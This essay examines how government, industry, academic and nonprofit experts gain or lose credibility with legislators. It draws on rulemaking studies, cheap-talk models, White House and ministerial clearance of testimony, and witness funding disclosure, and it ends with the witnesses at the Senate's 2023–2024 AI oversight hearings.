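In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) tried to measure changes to rules more precisely. They split EPA rules into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting requirement, and used a language model to match comments to the obligations they addressed. They then checked whether each obligation changed between the draft and the final rule. Their main analysis covers 12,243 obligations from 29 rulemakings.

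Obligations changed 69.0 percent of the time when five or more commenters addressed them, compared with 51.5 percent for the rest. This could mean that comments cause changes, or that controversial rules attract more comments and also change more. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the odds of a change were 1.54 times as high for those with many comments. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so comments might have had a sizable effect or none.

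Most of the changes were to obligations that no commenter had addressed. The agency's own experts may have found and fixed problems in the draft, which would fit the older finding that officials rely on people inside their agencies. Studies of comments would miss this influence because it would leave no citation. But the White House might have asked for the changes, or the agency might have been responding to comments the researchers hadn't read. About 57 percent of the EPA comments in the wider collection consisted only of an attachment, and Fan and Yao recovered the text of just 1,634 attachments from the rulemakings they studied in depth. Organizations often comment by PDF attachment, so the missing comments probably include many of the most technical ones.

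Fan and Yao sorted commenters only into organizations and individuals, using the titles of the comments, so their results can't show whether a state environment agency gets more changes than a university. A trivial change can also be a poor sign of influence. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, an older study of economically important rules, found that agencies made changes more than half the time when a comment asked only for clearer language, and significantly less often when it asked for a change of substance.

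*Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) provides a little evidence on whether a commenter's official position helps. It examined comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, about rules it proposed from 2010 to 2022. The commission was no more likely to cite comments from committee chairs and members of the majority party in its final rules than comments from other members, but it was more likely to cite higher-quality comments. If a committee chair's position doesn't help, a government scientist's title probably won't help much on its own. But the commission may have acted on powerful members' concerns without citing them, or cited good comments without acting on them.

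Outside experts may now have fewer opportunities to comment than in the years these studies cover. In *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) argue that the administration has restricted public participation in rulemaking in broad and novel ways. When an agency skips the comment period, outside experts lose their formal way of reaching it. The agency's own scientists don't necessarily gain influence, because officials in a hurry can ignore them too. Hart-Curran and Kranz describe an effort to deregulate quickly with limited expertise and data.

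### When the rules require an expert's number

Some government experts have weight because a rule requires policymakers to use their work. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimates are the clearest example. Congress sets limits on spending and revenue, and a member can raise an objection, called a point of order, to a bill that would break them. The budget committees usually rely on the office's estimates to decide whether a bill breaks the limits. In the Senate, setting such an objection aside generally takes 60 of the 100 votes.

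Suppose the office estimates that the bill on lead kits would cost $300 million over ten years, which is over the limit. A senator who supports the bill is convinced that it would really cost $100 million, and a careful paper by a university economist supports her figure. She still has to cut the bill, find savings elsewhere or win 60 votes, because the limit is applied using the office's estimate, even though she finds the economist's paper more credible.

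This kind of weight belongs to the office, so an economist gets it by joining the staff that prepares the estimates. Legislators wouldn't necessarily believe her more, and she wouldn't get the same weight from a job at an agency whose estimates have no role in the budget rules.

In practice, the office's estimates have both kinds of weight. Members quote them to win arguments as well as to enforce limits, and Congress might never have given them this role if it hadn't considered the office reasonably fair. A researcher could try to separate the two by comparing how legislators treat the cost estimates and the office's other reports, which don't trigger a point of order. If members largely ignored the other reports, this would suggest that most of the estimates' influence comes from the rules.

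The rules also depend on a majority willing to keep them. In 2025, Senate Republicans passed a large tax bill by counting the extension of expiring tax cuts as if it cost nothing. The chair of the Budget Committee claimed the authority to choose this method. Using its usual method, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would add more than $3 trillion to deficits over ten years. Senators still had that estimate, but it no longer determined which limits the bill had to meet.

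## Why a government post could add or remove credibility

When Congress enforces its budget limits, a senator has to use the Congressional Budget Office's estimate whether or not she believes it. No such rule covers what most experts say, so a legislator who can't check their claims has to decide whether to believe them. Political scientists and economists have built models of this decision. The models help explain why the same government post could make an expert more credible to one legislator and less credible to another, but they don't measure how legislators behave.

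### When a listener believes a speaker

In their 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma*, the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins asked when people who know little about a subject will believe someone else's advice. Lupia (2004) presents their model in a set of slides of the same name. A listener has to choose between two options, such as voting for or against the bill on lead kits, and doesn't know which is better for her. A speaker gives her advice but may be lying. The listener thinks there is a probability c that he shares her interests and a probability k that he knows which option is better for her.

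If nothing outside the conversation gives the speaker a reason to be honest, a knowledgeable speaker tells the truth when he shares the listener's interests and lies when he doesn't. Lupia proves that a speaker can then persuade a listener only if she thinks he is more likely than not to share her interests and sees some chance that he is knowledgeable.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the kit is unsafe, and an expert who certainly knows tells her that it is. Her new estimate should be

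0.4c / (0.4c + 0.6(1 − c)).

If c is 0.9, her estimate rises to 86 percent. If c is 0.6, it rises only to 50 percent, and if c is 0.5, it stays at 40. If c is 0.9 but the expert has only a 50 percent chance of knowing the answer and guesses when he doesn't, her estimate rises only to 61 percent.

Whether a speaker persuades a listener depends on what she believes about him, and he can mislead her if those beliefs are wrong. A legislator who wrongly thinks a lobbyist shares her interests can end up worse informed than if she had ignored him.

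Outside forces can make up for a lack of shared interests. Lupia and McCubbins consider three: someone may check the speaker's claim, he may pay a penalty for lying, or he may have to make a visible and costly effort to speak at all. In their model of checking, there is a probability v that the listener hears the truth regardless of what the speaker wanted to tell her. In the example, this replaces c with

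v + (1 − v)c.

An expert with c = 0.3 would normally persuade nobody. If there is a 50 percent chance that someone will check and correct his claim, the figure rises to 0.65, which is enough to make the legislator think the kit is probably unsafe.

Lupia and McCubbins tested their ideas in a laboratory, where subjects earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser told them "heads" or "tails", and hidden die rolls determined whether he knew the answer and whether his interests matched theirs. Some rounds added checking, penalties or a charge for speaking. They also surveyed 1,464 people, attributing a view on prison spending to one of two talk show hosts and asking respondents how much he knew and how often they agreed with him. Lupia concludes that a speaker's influence depends fundamentally on how knowledgeable and trustworthy listeners think he is, and that the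 effect of his ideology depends on those perceptions. Neither study was of legislators. If the conclusion holds for them, a government post affects an expert's credibility through what legislators infer from it about the expert's knowledge and interests, and they may infer different things.

### Four witnesses on lead kits

The agency scientist's post should make her seem more knowledgeable, but its effect on trust depends on whether legislators think the agency shares their goals. Auditors can check the agency's figures, which should make her more credible. But penalties add credibility only if they are for false statements, and an official's superiors may punish her for a true statement they dislike. If they also have to approve her testimony, legislators have reason to wonder what her superiors removed. The new category of officials whom agencies can dismiss at will could make this problem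 worse.

The company researcher may know more than anyone else about testing equipment, but her employer would lose sales if towns bought the cheap kit. Legislators have more reason to believe her if another laboratory can repeat her tests, or if customers could sue the company over a false claim. Paying for a large trial would show that the company cares about the outcome, but not that it reported the results honestly.

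A professor usually has no evident stake in the kit, and other researchers can check his published work and damage his reputation if it is wrong. But he may know less about how small towns would use the kit, and some legislators may doubt that he shares their interests, as the Republican aides who distrust academics apparently do.

The nonprofit analyst works for a group with a public cause. Legislators who support the cause may think he shares their interests more than the other witnesses do, while its opponents may think he shares theirs least. He also needs legislators to take his calls next year, so giving them a false figure could hurt him badly, even if nobody punishes him formally.

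### Advice from an expert who wants something

Experts and legislators often agree on part of what they want. An agency and a committee may both want safe water, but the agency may want to spend more on it than the committee does. *Strategic Information Transmission*, by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), models how much an expert can communicate in this situation.

Suppose a legislator has to decide how much to spend on water testing. Given the facts, the right amount for her could be anything from $0 to $100 million, with every amount equally likely. Only the agency scientist knows the facts. If we rescale the range to run from 0 to 1 and call the right amount θ, the scientist wants the legislator to spend θ + b. The number b is her bias, and both of them know it. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between actual spending and what that side wants:

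legislator's loss = (spending − θ)²

scientist's loss = (spending − θ − b)²

The scientist can't prove what she says, and she faces no penalty for lying. If b is 0.05 and the legislator believes any figure she gives, she will add $5 million to the true one. A legislator who expects this will subtract $5 million, but then the scientist will want to add more, so exact figures can't stay credible.

A vaguer statement can be credible. Crawford and Sobel show that in any equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, the scientist in effect reveals only which of several ranges contains θ. The legislator then spends the midpoint of that range.

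The scientist must have no reason to name the wrong range. Suppose θ lies exactly on the boundary between a lower range of length L and a higher range of length M. The midpoints are θ − L/2 and θ + M/2. She must be indifferent between them, so the amount she wants has to be halfway between the two:

θ + b = θ + (M − L)/4, which gives M = L + 4b.

Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. With N ranges, the lengths add up to 1 only if the lowest has length (1 − 2N(N − 1)b)/N, a formula that Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, use to test whether language models give honest advice. This length has to be positive, so the best equilibrium has the largest N for which

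2N(N − 1)b < 1.

The legislator's average squared error is then

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

For b = 0.05, the largest possible N is 3, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is below the limit of 1, while N = 4 would give 1.2. The error is then 1/108 + 0.0025 × 8/3, or about 0.016, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, without any advice.

| Bias b | Number of ranges N | Ranges ($ million) | Average squared error | Error removed by advice (%) |
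|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0–13, 13–47, 47–100 | 0.016 | 81 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0–30, 30–100 | 0.031 | 63 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0–100 | 0.083 | 0 |

When b is 0.25, the legislator learns nothing from the scientist. If she tried to distinguish low from high needs, the scientist would say "high" even when the towns needed almost nothing. She therefore spends $50 million whatever the scientist says.

The ranges also get wider towards the top, so a statement is more informative when it goes against what the expert wants. With a bias of 0.05, a scientist who says that the towns need little money narrows the answer to a range of $13 million, while one who says that they need a lot narrows it only to a range of $53 million.

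These are the best possible results, but there is always another equilibrium in which the legislator ignores the scientist. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4*, a lecture on the model, that both sides prefer the equilibrium with less error. The scientist's average loss is the legislator's error plus b², or about 0.018 when b is 0.05. If she could prove what she said, her loss would be 0.0025. A reputation for honesty, or an auditor who checks her figures, would therefore help her a lot even though she is biased.

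### One expert and two parties

Suppose the scientist wants to spend $5 million more than a member of the president's party would spend if he knew the facts, and $25 million more than a member of the opposition would. Then b is 0.05 for the first member and 0.25 for the second. If she briefs them separately, the first can learn which of three ranges is right and the second learns nothing, although she has the same training and evidence in both meetings.

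In this model, bias depends on both the speaker and the listener, so a job in government, at a company or at a nonprofit has no bias of its own. An analyst at a group that campaigns for lower spending might be within $5 million of the opposition member's position but far from that of the president's ally.

A legislator can do better with a biased expert who knows more than with an unbiased one who knows less. Suppose a professor wants exactly what each legislator wants but can estimate the right amount only with a typical error of $20 million. In units of $100 million, his advice leaves an average squared error of 0.2², or 0.04. The agency scientist's advice leaves the president's ally with one of 0.016, so the ally should prefer the scientist. The opposition member should prefer the professor. This could partly explain why House committees invite slightly fewer officials under divided government.

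If two parties want different spending levels given the same facts, an expert with her own preferred level can't agree with both (b = 0 for each). She can avoid this problem if she only wants her figures to be right and doesn't care what legislators do with them. The Congressional Budget Office's practice of making no policy recommendations may therefore help its credibility, but legislators still have to believe that its analysts aren't hiding a preference.

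A hearing differs from a private briefing because both parties hear the same testimony. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extends the model to several listeners and compares ways of communicating with them. In the example, if the scientist cares equally about both members and makes only one public statement, she acts as if her bias were 0.15, the average of 0.05 and 0.25. She can then distinguish two ranges, and the error is 0.043 for both members. The opposition member learns more than he would in private, and the president's ally learns less.

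This result doesn't fit hearings where the two parties form different opinions of the same witness, because in the model everyone knows the witness's bias and draws the same conclusion from her statement. Lupia and McCubbins's approach can explain such hearings more easily, because members may disagree about whether the witness is honest or knows the answer.

### Why a biased adviser can be useful

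The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in 1985 that it can be rational for a decision-maker, such as a legislator, to choose advice biased toward what she already believes over neutral advice, even if the biased advice is no cheaper and she doesn't value bias for its own sake.

In an invented example, a legislator thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the kit is safe, and she considers approving an unsafe kit as bad as rejecting a safe one. A neutral adviser correctly judges 80 percent of safe kits and 80 percent of unsafe ones. An adviser from the agency that developed the kit endorses 98 percent of safe kits but recognizes only 62 percent of unsafe ones. The legislator will be right 80 percent of the time if she follows the neutral adviser and 87 percent of the time if she follows the agency's adviser.

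The biased adviser helps because she rarely gives false alarms. After a warning from her, the legislator should be 93 percent sure that the kit is unsafe, compared with 63 percent after a warning from the neutral adviser. The biased adviser is much less useful to a legislator who starts out thinking there is only a 30 percent chance that the kit is safe. He needs an adviser who is unlikely to endorse the kit. If he followed the biased adviser, he would be right 73 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent without any advice and 80 percent with the neutral adviser.

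Myers (1998) applies Calvert's idea to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. She argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert leaders to a policy's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation can't, and that this matters especially to leaders who will have to answer for mistakes.

The same reasoning explains why people often believe experts who speak against their employers' interests. Suppose the researcher at the laboratory equipment company says that the cheap kit works. If she would say this 20 percent of the time if it were true and 1 percent of the time if it were false, her statement multiplies the odds that the kit works by 20. A legislator who started at 50 percent should now be 95 percent sure. If a researcher at the kit's manufacturer would always endorse it if it worked, and 80 percent of the time if it didn't, her endorsement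 would raise the same legislator's estimate from 50 percent to only 56 percent.

Government experts can also gain credibility by speaking against their employer's interest. When an agency scientist says that her own agency's program is failing, the president's opponents have little reason to think she is repeating the administration's line. But her superiors are less likely to let her say it. A company researcher who warns about her employer's product may lose some credibility with certain legislators if she moves to a regulator, because they expect regulators to issue warnings.

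Legislators can misjudge where an expert's interests lie. The equipment company may be about to sell a cheap kit of its own, or a large manufacturer may ask for strict rules because its smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow them. Companies may also admit to minor problems so that legislators trust them on major ones. A statement against interest is therefore strong evidence only if the expert or her employer really stands to lose from it.

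### Unknown bias, mixed motives and repeated dealings

In laboratory versions of Crawford and Sobel's game, people reveal less as their interests diverge, but Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that they often reveal more than the model predicts. The model's exact numbers therefore shouldn't be taken as predictions about real hearings, and an expert with b = 0.25 might still tell a legislator something useful.

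Legislators also seldom know exactly how biased an expert is. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a version of the model by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken in which the listener doesn't know whether the expert is biased upward. An unbiased expert can then communicate the exact truth when the right amount is low enough. In the water example, an unbiased agency scientist could convince a suspicious legislator that towns need very little money but would have trouble convincing him that they need a lot.

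A single number also can't fully describe what experts want. The agency scientist may want a larger budget, but she may also dislike lying and care about her reputation among other scientists. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Wojciech Olszewski in which some experts always tell the truth and the others want to seem honest. If this desire is strong enough, every expert in the model tells the whole truth. A post that attracts people who care about their scientific reputation could therefore add credibility even if the agency has a strong preference about policy.

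An expert can also be biased on one question and credible on another. Wolitzky describes a seller who has two goods and wants the buyer to buy either one. The buyer has no reason to believe the seller's claim that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller gains nothing by lying about that. This advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves both sides better off. Similarly, a legislator could distrust an agency's total budget request but still believe its scientist about which towns should get money first, as long as the agency doesn't favor particular towns.

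A policymaker's own bias can affect the information experts provide. *The Politics of Biased Information*, a 2009 article in the Journal of Politics, argues that if a policymaker's bias is strong enough, the information she receives will share it. If so, moving an expert into government won't necessarily give a minister with strong views better advice.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, an expert advises a legislator only once, but an agency and a committee may deal with each other for decades. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), an expert and a listener meet repeatedly and can renegotiate after one breaks an agreement. If they care enough about the future, the expert can tell the exact truth in return for a compromise in which the listener moves at most halfway towards what the expert wants.

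With b = 0.25, the legislator would spend up to $12.5 million more than she thought right, and in return the scientist would tell her exactly what the towns needed. Her loss would be at most 0.125², or 0.016, compared with 0.083 if she learned nothing. This bargain works only if both sides expect to stay long enough to benefit. A career scientist and a long-serving committee member may expect that, but a political appointee in the last year of a presidency has much less to lose by exaggerating.

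## What government and outside experts are allowed to say

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the agency scientist decides for herself what to tell the legislator, but in a real hearing she usually can't. A witness from the US executive branch normally presents the administration's position, and White House staff have usually read her written statement and may have changed it. Outside experts don't need the president's approval, but many have to consider the interests of an employer or funder.

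### How the White House clears testimony

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, reviews what agencies tell Congress about legislation. OMB (1979) set out the procedure in Circular A-19, which still applies. In *Legislative Coordination and Clearance*, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) reminded agencies of the procedure and said its two main goals are to keep what agencies tell Congress consistent with the president's policies and to have the administration speak "with one voice" about legislation.

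If a committee asks the agency scientist to testify on the bill on lead kits, her agency reviews her draft statement before the committee gets it. In the Defense Department's older *Testimony Clearance Flow Chart*, a statement goes through a security review and then to the department's legislative counsel, who must receive it three days before the hearing.

The agency then sends the draft to OMB, which should have at least five working days to review it. OMB passes it to other agencies that the bill affects and to other White House offices. One of them might object that the scientist's statement makes the kit sound worse than the president's proposal does. Staff settle most disagreements among themselves.

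OMB then tells the agency how the bill relates to the president's program. The strongest objection is that the bill is "not in accord" with the program, which means the president would consider a veto. "Not consistent with" signals major objections but a less definite veto threat.

Under Circular A-19, an agency that receives contrary advice from OMB on a bill has to review its position but doesn't have to change it. Vought's summary seems to leave less room for disagreement, because it describes OMB as resolving any issues and making sure that testimony fits administration policy. Even under the circular, the scientist can't insist on her own wording if her superiors accept OMB's advice. The committee may not find out that anyone disagreed, since agencies usually leave OMB's advice out of their testimony.

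The rules on budget testimony are stricter. OMB (2025) expects officials to support the president's budget decisions, so a government scientist who thinks her laboratory needs twice as much money can't ask for it in her official testimony.

Clearance has some gaps. Nobody can approve in advance an answer to an unexpected question at a hearing, although OMB clears the written answers that agencies send afterward. Agencies can also draft a bill for a committee without clearance, as long as they send OMB a copy and state that the draft doesn't commit the administration. An agency expert could therefore help write a bill without being allowed to endorse it in public.

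### Speaking for a minister

British ministers have similar control over what civil servants tell Parliament. Under the Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014), better known as the Osmotherly Rules, a civil servant who appears before a committee represents her minister and follows the minister's directions. She can explain what a policy is, what the government wants it to achieve and how well it has worked. She should avoid giving personal opinions, comparing the merits of other policies, or revealing what she advised. If members press her, she should reply that her minister hasn't authorized her to go further.

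Ministers can also approve written evidence and decide which official to send. A committee can insist on someone else, because no formal restriction prevents it from summoning a named civil servant, according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The accountability of civil servants*. But that official would still have to follow the minister's instructions, so a committee could summon the government's best toxicologist and still not learn which test she would choose.

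Parliament never endorsed these rules, as Vize notes in Civil Service World. *Select committee chairs reject rules on quizzing civil servants* (Chambers, 2012) quotes Alan Beith, then chair of the committee of select committee chairs, as saying that the government shouldn't make rules that might restrict Parliament's work.

The officials responsible for the government's largest projects have more freedom, as they can tell a committee that a minister's changes to a project affected its cost or schedule, and what they advised at the time. Departments also must not discipline any civil servant for giving evidence. These rules make an official somewhat more believable when she reports bad news, but neither lets an ordinary scientific adviser argue against her minister's policy.

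### A paragraph the scientist didn't write

One American case shows how clearance can change a scientist's conclusions. In May 1989 James Hansen, who directed a NASA climate research institute, testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore. He argued in his written statement that more greenhouse gases would probably intensify droughts in many regions. The statement then said, in the first person, that such results were not reliable predictions. Gore asked why he had contradicted himself.

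Hansen replied that he hadn't written that paragraph. Hansen (1989) explained in *Climate Surprises* that it had come from OMB's review and that he had objected to it. He accepted that the White House could review what he said about policy, but not that it could rewrite his scientific conclusions. His statement already began with a notice that it didn't represent government policy or a scientific consensus.

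Hansen had expected Gore's question. In later testimony to the House, *Political Interference with Government Climate Change Science*, Hansen (2007) said NASA headquarters had told him to accept OMB's changes or not testify. He agreed to the changes, then faxed Gore to ask him to raise them at the hearing. The committee heard Hansen's real opinion only because he was willing to embarrass the White House and the chair agreed to help.

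It is less clear whether OMB's edits made the science worse. Hansen acknowledged in 2007 that some other scientists agreed with them. A Christian Science Monitor editorial from the time, *Stop Playing Global-Warming Word Games*, argued that he had claimed more certainty than the evidence supported, but it still condemned OMB for attributing to him an opinion he didn't hold. Hansen's accounts of one edit also differ. OMB added a sentence saying nobody knew how much natural processes contributed to the growth of greenhouse gases. At the hearing, after negotiating a change to the sentence, Hansen called it scientifically correct, although he wouldn't have included it. In 2007 he called the addition misleading.

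In 2019, the White House barred Rod Schoonover, a State Department intelligence analyst and former chemistry professor, from submitting written testimony on climate change to the House Intelligence Committee. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House blocked intelligence aide's written testimony on climate change* (2019), White House officials wanted to cut several pages of climate science from his 12-page statement, but the State Department refused. White House officials still let him speak, and he told the committee that the planet was warming and that this could threaten the United States. His detailed evidence and citations didn't go into the record, and he resigned the following month, as Eos reported.

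Schoonover would have had no such trouble if he had still been a professor, but he might not have been invited, since the committee's other two witnesses that day were also intelligence officials. Hansen and Schoonover are well known because they protested, so their cases don't show how often clearance changes scientific testimony. Many edits probably correct mistakes or settle trivial disputes between agencies, and some officials have presumably accepted more serious edits without telling anyone.

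### Speaking without clearance

Officials can sometimes avoid clearance by testifying as private citizens. Hansen did this at a hearing earlier in the 1980s, after a NASA official told him he had the right to, and he said he never felt any repercussions. A witness who does this is no longer speaking in her official capacity, so she can't tell legislators what her agency will do. But they will still know where she works, so she may keep much of the credibility that comes with her post.

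The law also protects federal employees who give Congress information. Congress passed the first version in 1912, after two presidents had restricted employees' contact with legislators. The current version, *Employees' right to petition Congress* (2023) in the U.S. Code, bars anyone from interfering with employees' right to give information to Congress or its committees. In 1971 the postmaster general ordered the Postal Service to speak to Congress "with only one voice", through a single office. Congress responded by banning the use of federal money to pay any postal official who stopped employees from contacting legislators, and in 1997 it extended the ban to the whole government.

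These protections didn't help Congress much in 2003, when it was debating a bill to add prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the health program for older people. Richard Foster, Medicare's chief actuary, was a career official whom the government could remove only for cause. Legislators and their staff asked him what the bill would cost. According to the GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services—Chief Actuary's Communications with Congress* (2004), his politically appointed superior, Thomas Scully, ordered him not to answer without permission. Scully warned a congressional aide that sharing some of this information would get Foster fired "so fast his head would spin".

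Foster left several requests unanswered, and Congress passed the bill. Two months later the administration announced that the bill could cost $534 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office had estimated $395 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medicare Secrecy Is Called Unethical*. Nobody seems to have doubted Foster's methods. GAO found no sign that Scully objected to them, and Foster had given similar analyses to OMB.

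GAO concluded that the department couldn't lawfully use its funds to pay Scully's salary. But California Healthline's *CMS Did Not Violate Law by Barring Medicare Cost Estimates* reports that the department's own inspector general found Scully had broken no law. Justice Department lawyers also questioned whether the salary ban was constitutional. GAO later applied the same ban to two housing department officials who had kept a regional director from speaking to committees. Such a penalty may deter some superiors, but it comes too late to help legislators who have already voted.

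Experts in legislative support agencies don't have this problem, since Circular A-19 doesn't cover the legislative branch. An economist at the Congressional Budget Office can publish an estimate that hurts the president's bill without asking the White House first. Circular A-19 also exempts executive agencies that have a specific legal right to send testimony to Congress without clearance. How freely a government expert can speak therefore depends on the agency as well as on whether the post is a career one.

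Former officials don't need clearance to speak either. They can describe how an agency works and say what they think of its policies, but they must still protect classified information, and their knowledge soon goes out of date. British rules are tighter, because the Cabinet Office expects former civil servants to follow its guidance when they give evidence about their time in government.

### Keeping quiet without an order

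Many scientists may censor themselves before anyone at OMB sees a draft. The Union of Concerned Scientists surveyed federal scientists in 2018 and described the results in testimony to a House committee (InsuranceNewsNet, *House Natural Resources Committee Issues Testimony From Union of Concerned Scientists*). About 20 percent of respondents said someone had asked or told them to avoid politically contentious topics, and 26 percent said they had avoided such topics or certain scientific terms without an explicit order. At agencies that work on climate change, 18 percent said someone had asked them to leave the phrase "climate change" out of their work.

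About 4,000 scientists answered, judging by the counts behind these percentages. Those who had experienced interference had more reason to respond, and the group that ran the survey was campaigning for a law to protect federal scientists, so the true shares could be much lower. The survey is also eight years old and asked about scientists' work in general, not about testimony. It is still useful evidence that a count of altered statements would miss part of the problem, because OMB has no finding to delete if an agency scientist never studies whether the kit fails in small towns.

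In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", that changed how agencies oversee their scientists' work. It requires agencies to rely on science that meets criteria including reproducibility, openness about errors and uncertainty, and unbiased peer review. It also restored the scientific integrity policies that agencies had before the Biden administration, until agencies could write new ones. A senior appointee in each agency supervises the handling of alleged violations, and the agency can respond by correcting scientific information or referring an employee for discipline.

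Supporters of the order argue that too many published findings fail when other researchers repeat the work, and that agencies have sometimes presented worst cases as if they were likely. The order cites agencies' reliance on a climate scenario with implausibly high emissions. It also directs agencies to consider dissenting views and protect the employees who hold them. If agencies applied these standards fairly, legislators who distrust government science would have more reason to believe it.

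Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order. Most critics accept reproducibility and peer review but object to letting appointees decide which findings meet the standard, because an appointee could reject any study by citing its normal uncertainty. Some important evidence, such as data on people's health after a chemical spill, also can't be reproduced exactly.

Hansen's case shows why this power is hard to judge in the abstract. OMB added a warning about uncertainty to his testimony, and the order calls for scientists to provide such warnings. The same sentence could be a fair caveat if Hansen's colleagues had asked for it, or political interference if the White House imposed it to delay action. How much the order restricts government experts will depend on whom agencies pick to apply it and whether scientists can appeal to someone outside the chain of command. Scientists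 in the new category of posts without normal job protection would risk the most by objecting.

### What an employer can keep private

Company researchers usually sign contracts that forbid them to reveal confidential information, including unpublished test results. In the water example, the company researcher might know from unpublished tests that her employer's laboratory equipment gives false readings in hard water. She could testify about the cheap kit's failures without mentioning this. The committee could subpoena the results, but it would first have to suspect that they existed.

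Professors generally don't need their university's approval to testify, and they can publicly contradict its president. But a professor who tests the kit with a company's money may have agreed to let the company review his paper before publication. A nonprofit analyst may have no formal restrictions but still avoid a conclusion that would upset the foundation that funds his program. These influences don't require anyone to edit a statement, so they may leave even less evidence than government clearance does.

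Legislators can take a funder's interests into account if they know who the funder is. Since 1997 the House has required nongovernmental witnesses to disclose certain federal grants and contracts. In 2015 it extended the requirement to foreign government payments related to the subject of the hearing, after the *New York Times* reported on foreign donations to think tanks.

*Foreign Influence at the Witness Table*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reviews disclosure forms from three House committees between 2016 and 2018 and finds large gaps. About 10 percent of nongovernmental witnesses before the Foreign Affairs Committee and 26 percent of those before the Appropriations Committee hadn't filed a form. At the Armed Services Committee, 77 percent had no publicly available form, though the committee said it had received some forms that it never posted.

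Witnesses also decided for themselves which payments were related to the hearing. Experts at the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, disclosed no related foreign funding on any of their forms. The United Arab Emirates alone gave the council at least $1 million in 2017. Some of the hearings may have had nothing to do with the Emirates, but one was about terrorism in Syria, where the Emirates had been involved in the civil war.

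Another gap was that experts invited as individuals didn't have to disclose their think tank's funding. Witnesses from the Brookings Institution told committees they were giving only their personal views, but committees almost always introduced them with their Brookings titles. The witnesses did provide a link to a list of donors, and all but one answered yes, as a precaution, to the question about foreign funding.

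POGO doesn't show that any donor changed what a witness said. Brookings told POGO that foreign governments provided less than 10 percent of its funding and had no say in what it published. The House has revised its disclosure rule since POGO's review, so some of these gaps may have closed. The Senate had no such rule at the time of the review, so senators who wanted to know who paid a witness had to ask.

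### Officials have interests too

These disclosure rules apply only to nongovernmental witnesses. Weinstein (1996) argued that government experts also have something to gain, in *Congressional Hearings and the Culture of Spending*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He counted 3,423 witnesses who testified before 15 House and Senate committees in 1995 and checked their organizations against a database of federal grants.

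| Witness in 1995 | Number | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal official, including members of Congress | 1,189 | 35 |
| Representative of an organization with a federal grant | 766 | 22 |
| Other | 1,468 | 43 |

More than half of the witnesses received a salary or grant from the federal government. Weinstein concluded that Congress heard mostly from people who benefited from federal spending, and that this made the budget harder to cut. He wanted the House to adopt the disclosure rule for grants, which it did soon afterwards.

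The first row of the table is believable, because federal agencies and Congress together had almost exactly the same share of seats in Ban and colleagues' much larger collection of witness lists. But some of those 1,189 officials were legislators, who don't depend on an agency's budget the way its staff do. The grant figure is a poor measure of self-interest, because a university with a grant for cancer research would count as a recipient even if its witness was a historian talking about banking. The 15 committees were those with complete witness lists, not a random sample, and they accounted for only about a quarter of the year's witnesses.

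Weinstein also claimed that witnesses who favored more expensive government outnumbered their opponents by four to one. He doesn't explain how he classified their testimony, and his employer wanted smaller government, so this figure deserves much less confidence than his counts. Even if the figure is right, it wouldn't show that money had influenced anyone, because people who think a program is valuable are more likely to work for it and would probably defend it in a hearing even without a salary to protect.

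His count does show that treating outside experts as independent of government can be misleading. About a third of the witnesses who didn't work for the federal government came from organizations that received its grants. If the professor in the lead kit hearing needed the environment agency to renew his grant next year, he could be as reluctant to criticize it as the agency's own scientist. A legislator who saw only his university's name on the witness list would have no reason to suspect this.

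## Who is heard on AI safety

A committee that wants to know about lead in drinking water can ask a government laboratory that has measured it for decades. Advanced AI is different because a few companies build the most capable systems and know things about them that nobody else does. A government expert on AI could be especially useful to legislators if she can find out what the companies know, but otherwise she may have little to tell them.

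### The Senate's first AI hearings

In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on "Oversight of AI". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed the 15 hours of testimony and labeled each of the 21 witnesses by affiliation. Her labels give these totals:

| Affiliation | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology company | 8 |
| University | 5 |
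| University and technology industry | 2 |
| AI ethics research and technology industry | 1 |
| Formerly at a technology company | 1 |
| Media company or trade association | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

The only one of the 21 witnesses with a government post was David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state, who testified at the hearing on election deepfakes (fabricated recordings and images). His office oversees elections, so he spoke as an official who has to deal with the technology rather than as a specialist in it. No federal official testified, though federal officials make up a quarter of congressional witnesses overall. At that rate, there would have been about five among the 21.

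The subject's novelty might explain the absence of government officials. Dye found that committees hear from more academics and fewer agency officials on new subjects, and seven of these witnesses, a third of the total, had a university affiliation. That is about four times the usual share for think tanks and universities combined. The government also had few AI specialists to send, since it created its AI safety institute only in 2023. Party conflict can't explain the absence, because Democrats controlled both the Senate and the White House. Six hearings of one subcommittee are a very small sample, though, and a series on military uses of AI would probably have included officials.

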